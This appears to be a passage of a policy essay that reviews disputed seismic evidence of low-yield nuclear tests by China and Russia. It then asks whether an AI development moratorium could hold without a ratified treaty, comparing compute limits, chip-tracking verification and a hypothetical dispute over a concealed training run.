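Decoupling, which means setting off the bomb in a large cavity, widens the range further. A bomb that explodes in close contact with rock crushes it and sends out a strong shock. In a cavity, the hot gas spreads its pressure over a much bigger surface, so the walls flex more than they break and less of the energy leaves as seismic waves. Liang cites a 2012 US National Academies study that gives a record 70-fold reduction for a test in a salt dome but an expected reduction of only 20- to 40-fold in rock. China's tests at Lop Nur were in granite or other rock, so an apparent yield of 10 tons could have been a real yield of 200 to 400 tons.

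| Possible cause of the signal | Energy released | Would it violate the zero-yield standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Small earthquake | No explosion | No |
| Chemical explosion in close contact with rock | About 5 tons to tens of tons | No |
| Nuclear explosion in close contact with rock | About 5 tons to tens of tons | Yes |
| Nuclear explosion in a rock cavity | 200 to 400 tons, if it looked like 10 | Yes |

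The magnitude is consistent with every row of the table. SWP argues that 200 to 400 tons is too much for the chemical explosions used in lawful weapons experiments, and so strongly suggests a nuclear test. But that estimate assumes that someone set off a device in a cavity, which is part of what the evidence has to establish. Without that assumption, the explosion, if it was one, may have been only about 10 tons.

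SWP also suggests that the second tremor came from the cavity collapsing. A collapse would happen where the explosion did, but the coordinates Floyd published for the two events are nearly 60 kilometres apart. Estimated locations for such tiny events can be badly wrong, so the distance does not rule out a collapse, but it does not support one either.

What China could have learned from a test depends on its size. According to the National Academies study, tests under 100 tons can help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons, and tests between 100 tons and a kiloton can help designers improve the implosion that compresses a bomb's core. China has more reason than the United States to want such data, because it has tested far less. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, takes the accusation seriously because secret American intelligence may support it and because it fits years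 of activity at Lop Nur, where satellite images show new construction and at least one new tunnel. But SWP notes that similar construction is visible at the American and Russian test sites.

Better analysis may still help. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) re-examines the day's records using waveform cross-correlation, which involves comparing recordings with stored signals from earlier events in the same area to find matches too faint for routine processing. Liang cites two specialists who think the network could use such stored signals to detect explosions of a few tons at known test sites. Even so, a test of around a hundred tons in a cavity could look as small as those explosions, and detecting a signal does not establish that its source was nuclear.

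To establish that, investigators would need radioactive traces, a site visit or intelligence that the United States has not released. A visit now would be years too late to detect the short-lived gases. China may have tested, but nobody appears to have shown publicly that it did. The Polish Institute of International Affairs' *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) found no confirmation from other governments in February, and the Arms Control Association still described the accusations as unconfirmed in October.

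### The accusation against Russia

The American case against Russia is older, and outsiders can check less of it. In 2019 US officials said that Russia was "probably" not keeping its moratorium in a manner consistent with the CTBT. DiNanno made a firmer claim, citing an official assessment that Russia had conducted supercritical tests, but he gave no date, place or magnitude. Russia denies the charge and has made similar allegations against the United States.

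In the Chinese case, seismologists at least have a signal to study. An experiment barely past criticality might not produce one, and outside scientists cannot search the records for an event without knowing when or where it happened.

### Attempts at repair

One easy way to strengthen the restraint would be for the nuclear powers to promise not to test first, as Kwong has proposed. Russia's position is already close to that, and China has urged the United States to renew the five powers' commitment to their moratoria. But American officials who believe Russia and China have already tested could order a test and still say that the United States had not gone first. The promise would help more if states also had a way to settle disputes about very small tests.

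In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, suggested that American, Russian and Chinese scientists bring radiation detectors to each other's subcritical experiments to check that no self-sustaining chain reaction took place. Campaigners had called for confidence-building measures at test sites as early as 2005, when some governments dismissed the idea as premature. According to SWP, the Biden administration later invited observers from the other four powers to Nevada, but China and Russia declined. Ajudeonu and colleagues also propose that states notify each other of the purpose and scope of subcritical experiments. Rusten proposes talks between experts on how each country understands its moratorium, and suggests that the United States and China ratify the CTBT at about the same time.

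Such measurements could build confidence in experiments that states declare, but they could not show what happened at Lop Nur in 2020. A state determined to cheat could also do so elsewhere or after the visitors left.

China now seems more open to visits. Atwood and Winkie reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (6 October 2026) that the two governments had been discussing them. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) says that China first raised the idea in meetings earlier in the year, and that the discussions covered American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha) reports in *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026) that officials also discussed test sites, and describes the contacts as preliminary and informal, mostly on the margins of meetings of the five powers. The Russian state agency 俄罗斯卫星通讯社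 (Sputnik) cites an American official in *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026) who said that Trump and Xi had not discussed the visits when they met in September.

The Foreign Service Journal (2026) recounts that after contacts in the late 1970s, American weapons scientists and intelligence staff visited nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities, including Lop Nur. What they learned about the rock and the depth of the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese weapons more precisely. Visitors could therefore help interpret seismic data even if they never watched an experiment, though China might see that as a reason to keep them out.

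The United States is meanwhile trying to improve detection on its own. In its Nevada experiment of 30 September 2026, the NNSA combined chemical explosives with radioactive tracers and took measurements with seismometers, pressure and electromagnetic sensors, and gas samplers. Its scientists will use the data to test their models of decoupled explosions. This could reduce the uncertainty in estimates like those for Lop Nur, but a government that distrusts Washington would probably want to examine the data and methods itself.

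Wider diplomacy has achieved less. The NPT Review Conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. The main obstacle was a dispute over Iran, and the conference never adopted the final draft's support for the CTBT. Negotiators had already dropped a passage on low-yield and subcritical testing, the subject on which the United States, Russia and China most need a common understanding.

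The CTBTO's funding is also uncertain. SWP reported in August that the American contribution for 2026 was still pending. The United States may still pay, but a prolonged shortfall could make it harder to maintain the monitoring stations and analyse their data.

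## Whether an AI moratorium could hold without a ratified treaty

The nuclear test moratoria seem to offer a quick route to a halt in AI development. The argument has three premises:

1. Rival states stopped testing nuclear weapons without a treaty in force.
2. The halt has held because the line was clear, breaches were visible, the actors were few and each gained from the others' restraint.
3. A moratorium on advanced AI development could have these features, or its supporters could build substitutes for them.

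If all three are true, an AI moratorium need not wait for ratification.

### Who defends the premises

Arms control writers defend the first premise. Kimball, for example, writes that the CTBT has established a global norm. The premise is true of confirmed tests. But today's moratoria are supported by a signed treaty and a monitoring network, which the failed pause of 1958 to 1961 lacked.

A moratorium can come before a treaty, though. The Singapore school of international studies RSIS (2024) describes moratoria as signals that can prepare the way for negotiations, and gives those of the nuclear powers as an example. The American, Russian and British moratoria fit that description, but China and France tested while the CTBT talks were under way.

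Writers defend parts of the second premise. The commentary *What if Anthropic is right* says nuclear verification worked partly because test explosions "left unmistakable signatures". The full list of four features is a reconstruction from the usual explanations of why the five powers have not tested, and the record can't prove that they caused the restraint. The line between banned and permitted tests wasn't fully clear at first, since three of the moratoria began before Clinton accepted zero yield in 1995.

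Researchers on AI verification defend the third premise's claim about visibility, but most have formal agreements in mind. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats binding treaties with inspections as the strongest precedents. The inference from the test moratoria to an AI moratorium without a ratified treaty is again a reconstruction.

Scholars seem to have paid the test ban little attention as a model for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It mentions treaties on missiles, strategic arms, non-proliferation, and chemical and biological weapons, as well as the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. It does not mention the CTBT or the test moratoria, though some of the 43 works may.

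Hatz also argues that a nuclear comparison can still be useful where the technologies differ. It can supply concepts for describing rivalry, make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and warn against policies that would fail for AI. By that standard, the test ban is worth examining even if one of the premises is false.

### What the AI proposals ask for

*When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for the Anthropic Institute in June 2026, calls for an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", meaning development of the most capable models. Favaro and Clark worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. They expect Anthropic would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. They say a credible pause needs a trigger, a condition for ending it and someone to settle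 disputes, but they do not propose any of these.

In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing outside evaluators working inside each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then a global arrangement (Amodei, 2026). He wants to slow progress without halting training.

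At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve future ones. Anthropic can withdraw this promise, just as a state can withdraw a test moratorium. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly short. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

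The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligent AI built with current methods to cause human extinction, published a much stricter plan in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It limits the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer may use to train a model:

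- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the agreement bans training.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²², they need neither.

The coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones and keep any group with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in monitored facilities. It would also restrict research that makes general AI more capable, but people could keep using existing models. The halt could last decades, until researchers had a long record of making AI systems reliably follow human intentions. The authors concede that the political will does not exist yet, so they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

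### How a training run differs from a test

| | Nuclear test explosion | Large training run |
|---|---|---|
| Where the line falls | A self-sustaining chain reaction | A chosen amount of computation |
| Whether the line stays meaningful | Yes, physics fixes it | Better algorithms erode it |
| What outsiders can detect | Shock waves, sometimes radioactive gas | Electricity use and heat, much like other computing |
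| What remains afterwards | A cavity and radioactive material | A model that its owner can copy and hide |
| Who carries it out | Government laboratories | Mostly private companies |
| What remains lawful | Simulation and subcritical experiments | Depends on the agreement; MIRI's allows existing models |
| What a successful cheat gains | Data for improving weapons | Possibly a lead in a technology with many uses |

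### Whether the line could be clear

The zero-yield standard rests on a physical boundary that new discoveries will not change, and AI has no known equivalent. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous, so they use the amount of computation as a proxy for danger and set the limit low.

They also cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the proposed limit. On this trend, a developer could train an equally capable model within the limit after about 15 months. After a little over four years, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only 10²², so a developer could train it without any monitoring.

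Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

Governments could keep lowering the limit, but it would eventually cover ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues do not want anyone to monitor. They would therefore restrict research as well. A research restriction is much less like the test moratoria than the limit is, because the moratoria let weapons scientists keep working. Inspectors would also have to judge which ideas advance general AI, a far vaguer boundary than criticality.

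Slower development is no easier to define than a halt. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that "no one knows what that means". Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, offer a concrete definition: a cap on the share of a company's computing power that goes to making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year. Better algorithms would not make the cap obsolete, but auditors would have to separate capability research from other work.

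A rough limit might still be enough to start with. The nuclear moratoria began with one, and a 100-kiloton test was easy to recognise as a violation without a definition of zero yield. Disputes are more likely over activity close to the limit, as the accusations about low-yield tests show, and AI developers would move closer to the limit as their algorithms improved.

### Whether others would notice a breach

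*When AI builds itself* concedes that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". The LessWrong forum essay *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen* argues that a state can hardly test a nuclear weapon undetected, even underground, but that developers could hide frontier AI work. It calls a pause "meaningless" if nobody can detect violations.

The essay overstates how visible nuclear tests are, since the International Monitoring System can miss small or decoupled ones. The moratoria have held despite that gap, perhaps because the major powers learn little from small tests. A hidden training run could be worth far more to a violator, so an AI moratorium would probably need better detection than the test ban has.

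Several researchers think that violations of an AI moratorium could be detected. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) finds verification relatively tractable for AI development that needs very large numbers of specialised chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking the chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies can make them. Searching could also miss a training run that developers spread over many sites, none of which looks suspicious alone.

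Under their approach, inspectors first count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. The operator keeps a record of what every chip does, and inspectors check it by rerunning some of the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. If the unexplained chip time is too short for a forbidden training run, the operator has shown that it complied. Inspectors could also restrict how much data flows between groups of chips. Chatbots could still run under this limit because they need to send out only text, whereas chips that train a model together must exchange far more data.

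Most of these methods need years of development, though physical access can often make up for immature technology. Scher and Thiergart warn that a determined government might defeat some of the methods. Dean and Larsen (2026), in the full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, likewise find their own basic auditing scheme too weak to verify a slowdown, though they think extra measures could limit its error to about 6 percent. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, identifies forbidden work on computers that nobody effectively monitors as the recurring weak point.

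Verifying an AI moratorium would depend almost entirely on the consent of the monitored state. Seismic stations can detect a large nuclear test from another country, but an AI moratorium would need inspectors almost from the first day, and the test moratoria do not include inspections.

Ratifying a treaty does not guarantee that compliance can be verified. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention, which is in force, has no formal verification system and that some members violated it. The CTBT has a working monitoring network but is not in force. Governments can also grant access without ratifying a treaty, as recent talks between the United States and China about visiting each other's nuclear sites suggest. An AI moratorium could therefore start without a ratified treaty, but probably not without an agreement on access.

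### How many actors would have to agree

An AI moratorium might need fewer governments to take part than the test ban did. Scher and colleagues treat the United States and China as indispensable because most frontier development happens there. They expect those two to be able to bring in or restrain almost everyone else.

A president can stop nuclear testing by giving an order to government laboratories, but stopping AI training means controlling private companies, which probably requires new law. Leicht and Singer write in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026) that American companies may face antitrust trouble if they coordinate a slowdown themselves. Leicht thinks that if even one major company stayed outside the consensus, almost as much risk would remain as before. In September, he described Trump as uninterested.

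Outsiders also matter more to an AI moratorium than to a nuclear test moratorium. The five powers could keep their moratoria while North Korea tested, but a company that kept training while its rivals paused could overtake them. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that a joint American and Chinese pause without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years.

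### Whether restraint would pay

The nuclear powers stopped testing after they had run many tests and had substitutes for them, but AI companies would have to stop while still expecting large gains. The LessWrong essay adds that nobody wants bombs to keep getting more powerful forever, whereas AI developers see no point at which AI is intelligent enough.

China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September proposal as fearmongering, though Singer expects that view to change if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that Beijing will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Hatz reports a similar explanation for the failure of the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

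The proposer's motives can also look suspect. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public days before publishing its June proposal.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) notes that even Amodei calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland replies that making AI safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so the United States should pause quickly and try to negotiate. If China refused, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without falling behind.

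The strongest argument that governments share an interest in a moratorium is that advanced AI could endanger whoever builds it. A nuclear test does not threaten to destroy the country that conducts it, but Scher and colleagues think a superintelligent system might destroy everyone. A government that believed this would want to stop even if it were ahead. It would still need assurance that the others would stop too. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that this assurance can come from confidence that the other side is constrained, without trust in its intentions. The argument from shared danger is unlikely to persuade a government that considers the danger remote, and neither Washington nor Beijing currently acts as if it were convinced.

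Substitutes could reduce what AI companies sacrifice under a moratorium. In one example from Larsen and Dean, a company cuts capability research from about two-thirds of its computing to a fifth and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 percent. The company would keep earning money, but it would not get the more capable model it wanted, so serving customers is a poorer substitute for capability research than simulation is for nuclear testing.

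### A suspected breach between two states

Suppose State A and State B each promise, without ratifying a treaty, to conduct no training run above 10²⁴ operations. Seven months later, State A has evidence from its satellites and informants that a data centre in State B with 20,000 advanced chips ran at nearly full power for ten days. State B had said that the site served customers, whose demand normally falls at night.

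If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the site could have reached the limit in 14 hours. State A knows that a breach was possible. But the chips may have processed a backlog of documents, run AI agents around the clock or trained several small models, all within the limit. As with the tremors near Lop Nur, the evidence is consistent with either a violation or permitted activity.

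To settle the matter, State A needs an account of how State B used the chips. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 280,000 chip-hours, and the site had 4.8 million available over the ten days. State B would have to explain more than 94 percent of that time to rule out a single forbidden run. An audit with a 6 percent error, the accuracy that Dean and Larsen hope for in a different scheme, would leave 288,000 chip-hours in doubt, just enough to hide one run. A limit on individual runs therefore needs stricter accounting than a cap on a company's overall share of research, and a bigger site or a longer period would make the task harder.

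State B must also have kept the records from the start. Inspectors at a nuclear test site can look for a cavity or radioactive gas, but chips that trained a forbidden model look the same afterwards as chips that answered customers' questions. Without records, a visit would mainly establish that the chips were still there. If tamper-resistant equipment had saved samples of the chips' memory during the ten days, inspectors could compare them with the declared jobs and repeat some of those jobs elsewhere. They could also interview staff in private.

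Inspectors would then need to know whether other sites had been involved. Even a perfect account of the site's 20,000 chips would not reveal 5,000 undeclared ones in another city, which could reach the limit in a little over two days. State A would need production and sales records to see whether any chips were missing. It might also have to disclose some of its intelligence to explain its suspicion, while State B would want to protect its companies' models and code from the inspectors.

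The two promises provide for none of this. State B could refuse a visit without breaking its promise, and State A could end its own moratorium the same day. State A's companies would have a strong case for ending it, because if the suspicion were correct, every week of waiting could put them further behind. American accusations about small nuclear tests have continued for years without ending the moratoria, but an AI moratorium might not survive such a long dispute.

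The states could prepare for such a case in an exchange of letters that needs no ratification. They could borrow the CTBT's deadlines for explanations and inspections, and name a technical panel to assess the evidence. State B could also agree to shut down the suspect chips until the inspectors had finished, so that State A would lose less by waiting.
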